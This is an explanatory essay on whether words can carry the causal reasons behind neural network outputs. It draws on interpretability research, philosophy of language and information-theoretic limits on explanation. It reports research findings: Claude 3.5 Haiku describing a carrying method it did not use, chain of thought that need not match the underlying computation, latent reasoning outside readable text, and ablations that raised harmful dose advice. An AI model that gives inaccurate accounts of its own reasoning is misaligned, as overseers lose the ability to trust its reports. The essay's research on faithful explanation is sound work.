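# Can natural language carry the causal reasons behind a neural network's output?

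## What the question asks: networks, causes and explanations in words

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules it follows by adjusting its weights, the stored numbers used in this arithmetic, until its outputs on a large body of examples are good enough. The networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which take in text and produce text. People routinely ask these models, or other tools, to explain in words why a model gave a particular answer. How much of the real cause such words can carry is partly a technical question about networks and partly an old philosophical question about what explanations are and what language can express.

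Researchers can have full access to a neural network's workings and still not understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can know every weight, compute the output for any input, repeat an experiment exactly and change any number in the middle of a run. Biologists have nothing like this access to a cell. But the researchers are like someone who has a perfect copy of a book in an unknown script and cannot read it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attribute the problem to training, in which people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's internals how it produces its behaviour.

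### How a language model produces text

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose the input is "Paris is the capital of". The model first splits this into tokens, which are the words or parts of words that it reads and writes. It looks up a list of numbers for each token in the text, then revises these lists layer by layer. An activation is one of these lists at a given point in the computation, such as the list for "of" after the tenth layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use for their experiments in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, each list contains about 4,000 numbers.

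A layer does two things. Its attention step moves information between positions, so that the list at "of" can take in something from the list at "Paris". Its feed-forward step then transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add to what is already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses in one line:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward)

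Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, and each Δ is the list of numbers that the step contributes. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one token, most likely "France" here. Running the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

To continue writing, the model adds the new token to the end of the text and runs again on the longer sequence. This loop matters for reasoning because a forward pass can do an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can take one after another. A chain of thought, the text a model writes as intermediate steps before its answer, allows more steps. The model can write down a result that took all the layers to compute, and the next pass can start from it. *Quantifying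 the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that an ordinary transformer has no other way to carry a result from its late layers back to its early ones.

So a chain of thought is part of the cause of the answer, since the later passes take it as input. It also reads like an account of how the network reached the answer, but nothing in the loop just described forces the written steps to match the arithmetic the network does between them.

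### Causes, and accounts of causes

A smoke alarm goes off in a kitchen while someone is making toast. The smoke is a causal reason for the noise, because without it the alarm would have stayed quiet. The radio was also playing, as it may every morning when the toast burns, but switching it off would have made no difference. For a neural network, a causal reason is a feature of the input or of the internal computation that, if changed, would have changed the output. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or activation, made to see how it affects the output. In the kitchen, an intervention would be to burn another slice with the window open and listen for the alarm.

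Language models encode grammatical features such as tense and number even where these are irrelevant to the task, according to research reviewed in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024). Finding information in an activation therefore does not show that the output depends on it. Researchers can test for dependence by intervening, which means changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Researchers asked one of its models for the capital of the state where Dallas is, found internal features that represented Texas, and swapped them for the corresponding California features. The answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

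*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, to show which claims different results support. If an activation correlates with refusals, one can say that it predicts refusal. If editing the activation produces more refusals, one can say that the edit changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not yet that the activation is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt. The definition of a causal reason concerns a single case (for this input, would changing A have changed B?), which an average effect over many prompts does not settle.

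The definition also misses redundant causes. If two pans are smoking, removing only one leaves the alarm ringing, so by the definition neither is a causal reason. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours in networks run along several redundant pathways. The natural fix is to treat the pathways as one feature and change them all at once, but that requires knowing where they are.

An explanation is faithful if its claims about what caused the output are true of the network. For an optical alarm, "Smoke from the toast scattered light on to the sensor" is faithful. Most people would also accept "The heat of the toaster set it off", but that explanation is unfaithful because this type of alarm does not measure heat. An explanation is complete if the network's behaviour in the stated range could be fully worked out from it. A complete explanation of the alarm would be something like a wiring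 diagram with the sensor's threshold and the battery's voltage, which would be enough to work out whether the alarm would ring at any density of smoke. The remainder is the part of the computation that an explanation leaves out. The sentence about smoke from the toast is true but leaves out the threshold and the battery, so these are its remainder.

Whether an explanation is faithful to a model is independent of whether people find it plausible. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no one could follow it or find it convincing. An explanation based on the features people say they would use to make the same prediction would sound entirely right, but it would have nothing to do with how the model works. Real cases fall between these extremes. Anthropic's researchers studied how a Claude model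 adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. That method is correct arithmetic, but it is not how the model computed the sum.

An explanation that gets the outputs right is not necessarily faithful either. Two sorting programs can return the same list for every input but use different methods, so an accurate description of one would be false of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, where the explanation and the model agree in their outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. The definition above is closer to explanatory faithfulness, but it requires only that the claims an explanation makes are true. Lyu and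 colleagues found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness in the field, and researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run.

An explanation can be complete only relative to a range of inputs and a level of precision. It might cover one prompt, all additions of two-digit numbers, or everything the network could ever receive, and it might predict only the most likely token or every probability to the last decimal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a network only at some chosen precision. In practice, completeness comes in degrees. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's parts that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

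### Three questions in one

Whether language can carry the causal reasons behind an output is at least three questions. Does any text exist that states the cause? Is any such text short enough for a person to read and use? Can a researcher, a tool or the model itself produce that text and check it?

A text can specify everything a model does and still be useless to a reader. One example is a printout of a model's eight billion weights, together with the rules of arithmetic the model follows. Reading it at one number a second would take about 250 years.

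In the addition case, a true account of the main steps fits in a sentence, but it was hard to find. The model gave a different account when asked, and identifying the true one took a purpose-built method. Anthropic says this method takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, and captures only a fraction of the total computation. Before such a method existed, someone could have written the true description, but no one could have told it apart from the wrong one.

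A text can also be easy to produce and hard to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a verbaliser, a model trained to turn another model's activation into text. It writes fluent paragraphs about any activation it receives, but some of them are wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text that the model under study had been reading. That kind of error is easy to catch by looking at the input. A false claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch, because there is no transcript of the reasoning to compare it with. Researchers can instead test such a claim by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes to match. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) obtained an explanation of an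 activation that described a plan to rhyme on "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to mention a mouse instead, converted the change back into numbers and added these to the activation. The poem's ending followed the edit about half the time. This is decent evidence that the explanation captured something causal, but it doesn't verify each line of the explanation.

"Short enough" depends on who is reading and why. A graph of how influence flows through the layers may be clear to a developer but mean nothing to a loan applicant. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can use a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

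### What there is to explain

People who disagree about explaining networks are sometimes talking about different objects. One person may want to explain the whole network, meaning everything it would do on any input. Another may want to explain a capability, such as comparing two numbers, which researchers study over a whole set of prompts. Others may want to explain a single output, such as why the network answered "Austin" to a particular prompt, or a single activation, meaning what a list of 4,000 numbers stands for and how it affects later computation. Even a single output can raise several questions. Li and colleagues, for example, train models to answer separately which input words mattered and which internal activations did. To test an activation, they run the model on "Paris is the capital of", replace the activation at one point with its counterpart from "Rome is the capital of",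 and record whether the prediction changes.

Arguments about length apply mainly to the whole network, or to its behaviour over a wide range of inputs. The argument that language can say everything applies to these too, and it also covers single outputs, since anyone who can state the full computation can state any one run of it. Claims that some knowledge is hard or impossible to put into words are about skills, so they apply to a whole network or one of its capabilities. Claims about missing vocabulary are about what activations stand for, and experiments that translate activations into English bear on these claims most directly. People are asking about single outputs when they ask how much reasoning a model did without writing it down, whether it left out a reason it could have given, and whether a true but partial explanation is worth having.

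### What counts as natural language

In the narrowest sense, natural language means everyday words, as in "the model had settled on a rhyme before it began the line". A wider sense adds the mathematics, diagrams and code found alongside words in any physics textbook, and so includes the equation for a layer given above. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a still wider sense to measure how much a model can compute between points that people can read. They count code, data files and even patches of images as "natural language", and concede that this makes the name slightly unfortunate. They exclude tokens that a developer adds to the vocabulary with no meaning inherited from human-made material, and activations that a model passes back to itself in place of words.

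The remaining sense allows newly coined terms, which interpretability researchers already use. An "induction head", for example, is a component that takes a token that occurred earlier in the text, finds the token that followed it last time, and makes that token more likely to come next, so that A B C A B leads to C. The phrase did not exist before researchers found the component, but a sentence of ordinary English was enough to introduce it. A term that people could learn only from many examples, without a definition, would be a harder case. Barez and colleagues allow for such terms. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information and add that it need not have any natural human description.

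There are four views to consider on how much words can express. The first is that language can state whatever a network computes, because a network is a finite object that follows definite rules. The second is that a complete explanation exists but is too long for anyone to read. The third, which has roots in the philosophy of skill, is that some of the knowledge that guides what a system does cannot be fully put into words, as seems true of knowing how to ride a bicycle. The fourth is that networks compute with concepts for which people have no words. A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone who thinks language can state everything may also think the result would be too long to read, and someone who thinks the words are missing today may expect people to coin them.

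## The view that whatever a network computes can be said

### Searle and Katz on what words can express

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle held that "whatever can be meant can be said". He called this an analytic truth, one that follows from what meaning and saying are. He granted that a language may lack the means to express a given thought, but said its speakers can add new terms or other devices to it. This makes the principle hard to refute, because a defender can answer any supposed counterexample by saying that the language needs a new word.

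Sergei Kuzeev opposes Searle's view with an equally common intuition, that words must have some built-in limits because people sometimes fail to put their thoughts into words. Searle can reply that the words could exist even if nobody finds them. A reviewer of *Speech Acts* raises a harder objection. If meaning exists apart from language, as a pain exists apart from the cry, then nothing guarantees that every meaning has a matching sentence.

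The American philosopher Jerrold Katz defended a similar principle, effability, which holds that every natural language has a sentence for every proposition, meaning everything a statement could assert. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* argues that if a language lacks a word, its speakers can coin one and define it with words they already have. They could also use the definition in place of the new word, though the sentence would be longer. Katz's hypothesis does not require all languages to be equally concise.

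Linguists have since proposed counterexamples. According to *Philosophy and Translatability*, a dissertation on the debate, these seriously damage Katz's exact formulation but may not refute slightly weaker ones. *Meaningfulness, the unsaid and translatability* (2015) proposes a compromise in which anything can be translated if one accepts a more complicated result. Some philosophers go much further and hold that no sentence fully encodes a proposition, even after every ambiguity is resolved. *You can say what you think* replies that people's thoughts are still generally expressible.

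Searle's principle is about what someone means, and nobody means a list of 4,000 numbers in the tenth layer of a language model. Applied to neural networks, the principle implies at most that a researcher who has understood what the numbers do can say so. It doesn't guarantee that she can come to understand them. Katz's principle covers more, since it applies to any proposition, including "the third number in this list is 0.27". But sentences of that sort are weak evidence for the power of language, as the next argument shows.

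### Listing the weights

Language can state everything a network computes, and the proof is short. The network has finitely many weights, each stored to finitely many digits, and it combines them with the input in a fixed series of additions, multiplications and a few other standard functions. Someone could therefore write out the whole computation in English, as instructions such as "multiply the first number by 0.0173 and add the second." A patient reader who followed them would arrive at the network's probabilities for any input. The text would be complete, and it would be faithful because every line would be true. For a single output, one could also write down every intermediate result.

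The proof is sound, but it shows only that a text exists, and the text has defects besides its length. The same procedure works for a network that has random weights and does nothing of interest, so the text doesn't capture what makes one network intelligible and another unintelligible. It also doesn't identify causes. Suppose a reader wants to know why a model continued "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The lines of arithmetic that handle "Paris" look just like the lines that handle "is". To find out which of them mattered, the reader has to change some numbers and redo the arithmetic, which is the same experiment a researcher would have run on the network.

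A better argument is that mechanisms can be described briefly at the right level of detail. A computer sorting a long list using bubble sort may carry out millions of operations. "Go through the list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeat until nothing moves" describes all of them, for lists of any length, and explains why the list ends up sorted. If networks contain mechanisms of this kind, a few sentences could state the causal reasons behind an output without listing the network's weights.

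A network that gives right answers on inputs it never saw in training has presumably learned something more compact than a table of answers, which is some reason to expect that what it computes can be put into words. Whether people can find what it learned and describe it is an empirical question, and the evidence is the mechanisms that researchers have decoded.

### Addition on a circle

The most thoroughly decoded example is a tiny transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model has one layer and, judging by its dimensions, about 227,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised these,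 and only much later began to get the remaining pairs right.

By then it had learned to do addition by rotation. It places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*, where

w = 2πk / 113

and *k* is a whole number that fixes how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The model uses five such circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its embedding, the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers, records the position of *a* on each circle as a cosine and a sine. The attention and feed-forward steps then combine the positions of the two inputs by a rule from school trigonometry:

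cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching rule gives the sine. Geometrically, the model rotates by *a* and then by *b*. A rotation that passes the starting point continues around the circle, so wrapping at 113 needs no extra step.

Finally, for every candidate *c* from 0 to 112, the output weights turn back by *c*, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)). This value is highest, at 1, when *c* is the correct answer. The model adds the results from the five circles and favours the candidate with the highest total. One circle would not separate the candidates well enough. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 on the circle with *k* = 14, barely less than the right answer, 37. Over all five circles, counted equally, 45 scores about 1.4 and 37 scores 5.

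Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines recovers 95 per cent of the variance in the scores the model gives to its candidate answers. Of the 512 units in the feed-forward step, 433 closely follow a simple formula involving only one of the circles, and replacing their activations with the formula's values left the model's accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the model's errors much worse, while keeping only those five cut its loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70 per cent. The rest of the scores' content slightly harmed the model's performance, so an explanation that leaves it out omits little of interest.

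The training history also fits the idea that networks settle on compact mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues trained the model with a penalty on large weights, which seems to have caused it to replace memorised answers with rotation, which needs smaller weights. Without this penalty or something like it, the networks never switched to rotation.

The full explanation needs trigonometry, so it counts as natural language only if the term includes a textbook's equations. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) conveys the main idea in everyday words, saying that the model represents numbers as rotations and then composes the rotations. A reader could predict from this description that the sum wraps around, but not which five frequencies the model uses.

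Other transformers trained on the same task learn a method called "Pizza" instead of the "Clock" described above. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes it as unfamiliar but interpretable. This supports the optimistic view, because it suggests that people can describe a procedure they did not already have in mind. But the two kinds of network need different explanations, even when their outputs match.

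### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A network built to do one sum is easier to explain than a commercial language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps out of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs, and many fit an English label. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to the output. They then tested the resulting explanation by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

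On the rough path for 36 + 59, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. On the path for the last digit, features that detect a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which in effect stores the fact that such numbers add up to something ending in 5. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is most likely 95, the model's answer.

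The label "adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" also applied outside explicit sums. The same feature was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. They could predict this change from the short English description, even though the text doesn't look like arithmetic, which is good evidence that the description names a real cause.

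When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers traced the computation in this conversational version of the prompt too and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. Its explanation was partly right, since one path does combine the 6 and the 9, but the computation involved no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that may not have given it access to its own method.

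The false report is a serious problem for anyone who relies on models' reports about themselves. But it is not evidence against the expressive power of language, because the researchers were able to describe in English what the model did. The model lacked a way to get from its computation to those words.

### Why words, and not heat maps or lists

One could accept all this and still prefer another medium, such as pictures. For years, image networks were usually explained with example images that excite a given unit, or with heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the output. In *Natural language descriptions of deep features*, Andreas remarks that people usually use language to describe complex decision rules to one another. A heat map can show that a network responded to a dog's head, but a phrase can specify what the heat map leaves open: whether the ears, the fur or the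 outline made the difference, and what the network will respond to in the next picture.

Jacob Andreas was the senior author of an early attempt to produce such phrases automatically. The system, MILAN, dates from 2022 and describes the individual units, or "neurons", of networks that process images. As MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* explains, it goes through thousands of images to find the regions that most excite a neuron, and then picks the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with those regions. This quantity compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

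PMI(description, regions) = log [ P(description, regions) / (P(description) × P(regions)) ]

A description that fits many neurons therefore scores poorly. In a network that recognises animals, "dog" may fit hundreds of neurons, whereas "the left side of ears on German shepherds", an example from the lead author, Evan Hernandez, fits only one.

The team used MILAN to examine networks trained on photographs with blurred faces, and found that many neurons still responded to faces. In another experiment, they used the descriptions to find and remove neurons that had picked up a misleading correlation, which raised the network's accuracy on the affected images by 5 per cent. Sarah Schwettmann, a co-author, valued language because it is open-ended and compositional, so a speaker can combine familiar words into descriptions that a fixed list of labels would not include. Natural language autoencoders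 apply this idea to the activations of language models. MIT News also reports that some of MILAN's descriptions were too vague, and that it guessed wrongly about concepts it had not learned. A description of what activates a neuron is also only a claim about correlation, at least until someone switches the neuron off and checks the effect.

More recent systems attempt to describe effects as well as triggers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, trace which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B contributed to an output, group those that play similar roles, and have language models write a label for each group. To score a label, they give it to another language model, which has to predict from it which words set the group off or which outputs the group promotes. They compared these labels with an expert's on eight groups from the Dallas and Austin example:

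| What the label describes | Expert's labels | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The input words that drive the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| The outputs the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The figures are correlations between predicted and actual values. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation unaccounted for, so the labels carry much of the information about each group, but not all of it.

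The same study tested some labels causally. With one prompt, Llama recommended dangerous doses of medicine in 28 per cent of its responses. When Arora and colleagues silenced a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect", the rate rose to 88 per cent, which fits the label. Silencing another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", stopped the harmful advice altogether, but the researchers suspect that in this case the group is involved in following instructions in general. If so, its label describes the topic of the prompt rather than what the neurons do.

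Arora and colleagues also argue that words will remain necessary however good the analysis of a model gets. Fully reverse-engineering a model into clean units would produce a formal description, which someone or something would still have to put into language people understand.

### Are the decoded cases typical?

Published mechanisms may be a biased sample, because researchers publish the ones they manage to decode, and those may be the ones simple enough to describe. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a small model on one task, that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits.

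Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample. Even in these examples, the diagrams contain uninterpretable "error nodes" that stand for whatever the 30 million features failed to reproduce. The simplified diagrams also leave out much of what the researchers can interpret, partly because it is uninteresting. For example, many of the features active during a sum seem to indicate only that the text is about numbers. The two-path explanation of 36 + 59 is therefore far from complete, though it is true as far as anyone can tell.

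The figure of a quarter dates from March 2025 and concerns one method and one model. The newer studies by Arora and colleagues and others measure different things, so they don't update it. It is also unclear what to conclude from the other three quarters. Those computations may have no short description, or the tools may have been too weak to find one. Some of the failures are surely due to the tools. The 2025 method took the model's attention patterns as given and could not explain why the model moved information from one position to another. A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features, which made it possible to describe part of what the earlier method had left unexplained.

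Other evidence suggests that descriptions get longer when researchers look at more cases. In one much-studied task, a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in three models and found that no single circuit performs the task. The circuit changes with the structure of the prompt, but the circuits fall into clusters, so a fair description of how a model does the task would need several clauses rather than the one earlier researchers had hoped for.

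Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report the most ambitious test so far in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a language model trained on ordinary text into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. To guard against flattering results, they required the output to stay about the same when they removed any combination of the supposedly idle pieces, including combinations chosen to change it as much as possible. They found that most of the pieces had recognisable roles, and used what they learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The model has 67 million weights, about 300 times as many as the one that adds modulo 113 but less than a hundredth as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

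Bushnaq and colleagues state that their approach assumes a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. They add in a footnote that this presupposes that networks beyond toy examples have such mechanisms at all. The better argument for the power of language rests on the same assumption. If a behaviour draws on most of the network at once, and no part of the computation can be separated from the rest, there may be no short description of it at any level, and the only complete description may be close to a list of the weights.

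## The view that a complete explanation is too long to read

A printout of a model's weights, with instructions for the arithmetic, is a complete explanation that nobody could read. Some researchers argue that no writer could reduce it to a few pages, because a capable network contains more information than a readable text can hold in any vocabulary or style. They support this with theorems. How much the theorems prove depends on what "complete" means, and on whether the thing to explain is a whole network or a single answer.

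### How much an activation and a paragraph can hold

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. An activation of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, can hold up to

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can hold at most log₂(128,000) bits, or about 17. A paragraph of 100 tokens can therefore hold at most 1,700 bits, about 1/39 of what the activation can hold. Matching the activation would take nearly 3,900 tokens, or several pages. The model computes an activation of this size at every layer for every token it reads. On these figures, a paragraph about an activation is a lossy channel, meaning that nobody can recover the exact activation from it.

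*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller model, with about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for an activation of 2,560 numbers, a gap of about 2,700-fold. The survey uses this gap to argue for latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps in its activations without writing them as text. If the gap is that large, it would also be hard to put an activation into words.

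### Why the comparison misleads

The figure of 65,536 bits is a capacity, and the amount of information stored may be much smaller. A one-terabyte disk that holds a single photograph still has a capacity of one terabyte, but someone who wants to share its contents needs to send only the photograph.

A prompt of 50 tokens takes at most 850 bits to write down, at 17 bits per token, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on it to recover all 65,536 bits of the activation. For that person, the activation therefore holds at most 850 bits of information. It probably holds far fewer, because ordinary prose is predictable and a good code would use much less than 17 bits for most tokens.

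In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so the activation determines the prompt. The distance between the two activations is a very smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Since some choice of weights separates the two prompts, only the second case is possible. Randomly chosen starting weights miss this set with probability 1, and the researchers show that training doesn't move them into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

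Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves to the second position. Recovering the prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between information being present in activations and being easy to read from them. It finds that the activations of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, come from exactly one text, but that computing which one is difficult.

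The theorem concerns exact real numbers. When each number is stored in 16 bits, there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than possible activations, so some long prompts must share an activation. This hardly matters for short prompts, and someone with the weights can in principle work out the activation from the prompt or the prompt from the activation.

But quoting the prompt doesn't explain the activation. Suppose a researcher asks what the activation at "of" represents after the tenth layer, and how it leads to "France". Telling her that the model had read "Paris is the capital of" doesn't help, because that answer would be the same for the second layer, the thirtieth layer, or any other model given the same prompt. The weights determine how the words are turned into numbers, and the 850 bits specify the activation only if the weights are already known.

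The length of a description therefore depends on what its reader already knows. A reader who could run the network in her head would need only the prompt, while one who knew nothing about which activations tend to occur might need all 65,536 bits. A human reader knows English and a good deal about France but not the weights, so neither the prompt's length nor the 65,536 bits measures how much information she would need.

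### How much a rough description can keep

An explanation doesn't have to return every digit. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded as part of information theory, gives the shortest description that keeps the error below a chosen level. The textbook case is a number that varies according to a bell curve, or Gaussian, with variance σ². If a description spends *R* bits on this number, the smallest average squared error it can achieve is

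D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

With no bits, the reader can only guess the average, and the error is the whole variance. Each further bit halves the typical error and so divides its square by four. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which runs from 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average to 1 for a perfect one. Here it is

1 − D/σ² = 1 − 2^(−2R)

Recovering 70 per cent of the variance means bringing D down to 0.3σ², which takes

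R = ½ log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.87 bits

For 4,096 independent numbers that all vary equally, the total is about 3,560 bits. This is only a twentieth of the activation's capacity, but it would still take about 210 tokens, each carrying its full 17 bits. A more precise description, capturing 99 per cent of the variance, would take about 13,600 bits.

A 100-token paragraph can carry at most 1,700 bits, so it could recover at most 44 per cent. Even that limit assumes a code that uses every token in the vocabulary equally often, which would look like gibberish. If readable English carried 5 bits per token, the limit would be about 16 per cent.

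If a readable paragraph nevertheless recovered 70 per cent of the variance in real activations, the formula would still be right, but its assumption that the 4,096 numbers are independent and equally variable would not hold. The numbers might move together, so that most of the variation lay along relatively few directions, meaning weighted combinations of the numbers. If 200 directions shared 90 per cent of the variance equally, a description could ignore the rest and recover 70 per cent of the total with about 217 bits, or 13 tokens. The paragraph could also succeed because the reader already knows which activations tend to occur and so needs less information to pick one out. Natural language autoencoders make it possible to measure how much variance a description recovers, because they translate activations into text and back.

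However, variance is an imperfect guide to causes. The formula gives an error in a direction that later layers don't use the same weight as an equal error in the direction that separates "Austin" from "Sacramento". A description that recovers 5 per cent of the variance could therefore include the reason for the answer while one that recovers 95 per cent omits it.

### The shortest program for a network

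The arithmetic so far concerns single activations. For whole networks, the usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object:

K(f) = the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f

The first million digits of π look random, but a program of a few lines can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity, K, is low. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No general method can compute K, so researchers use it to prove limits rather than to measure particular networks.

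Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function that approximates the network and is simple enough for people to follow, meaning that its complexity is below some threshold. An explanation significantly simpler than the network must give a different output for at least one input. If it gave the same output for every input, its program would also compute the network's outputs, and the network would be just as simple. A perfect explanation is therefore exactly as complex as the network's shortest description.

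The theorem is close to being true by definition, and it guarantees only one error. An explanation that failed on one input in a trillion would satisfy it and would be good enough for most purposes. Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That much stronger claim needs evidence about how often simple explanations fail, which the theorem doesn't provide.

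Rao's definition also leaves out a common kind of explanation, one that isn't a function assigning an output to every input. For example, "Smoke from the toast set off the alarm" doesn't specify an output for most inputs, so it doesn't give a wrong output for any of them.

For the network that adds modulo 113, the length of the shortest program depends heavily on the choice of *f*. If *f* is the network's answer to each pair of numbers, and the network always answers correctly, the shortest program is something like "add, then take the remainder on dividing by 113", which is far shorter than a list of the network's weights. If *f* is the exact score the network gives every candidate answer, the shortest program may be very long, because even the account in terms of five circles only approximates the scores. The first program predicts every answer without using circles. Kolmogorov complexity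 measures how hard it is to specify what a network does, and the shortest specification need not resemble how the network does it.

### Four conditions that cannot hold together

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They require an explanation to be "completely faithful", which most people would call complete, meaning that a fixed program could use it to compute the probability the model gives each possible output, to any precision.

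One can derive their inequality by imagining a sender who must send a model's output *y* to a receiver who already has the prompt *x*. The shortest possible message is the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*, and its length is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y|x).

The sender could also split the message into two parts. The first is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to *x*. If the explanation has |e| characters and each takes *L* bits, this part takes L|e| bits. The receiver can then compute the model's probabilities, so the second part can specify the output in a code that uses fewer bits for likelier outputs. An output with probability 1/2 takes about 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes about 3 bits, and in general an output *y* takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives it. The second part covers whatever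 remains uncertain once the receiver knows these probabilities.

The two parts together let the receiver reconstruct *y*, so apart from some overheads they can't be shorter than the shortest message that does so:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The term with the factor of 2 accounts for marking where the explanation ends. The constant *c* is the same for every model, prompt and output. Suzuki and Wang don't give its value, but it is negative because it accounts for the programs that interpret the explanation and decode the output. They then average both sides over the prompts and outputs that occur where the model operates.

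If the average of C(y|x) is large, the left side must be large too, so either the model gives low probabilities to the outputs that occur, which means it performs badly, or its explanations are long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. The proof uses shortness in place of interpretability, on the grounds that nobody can interpret a text that is too long to read.

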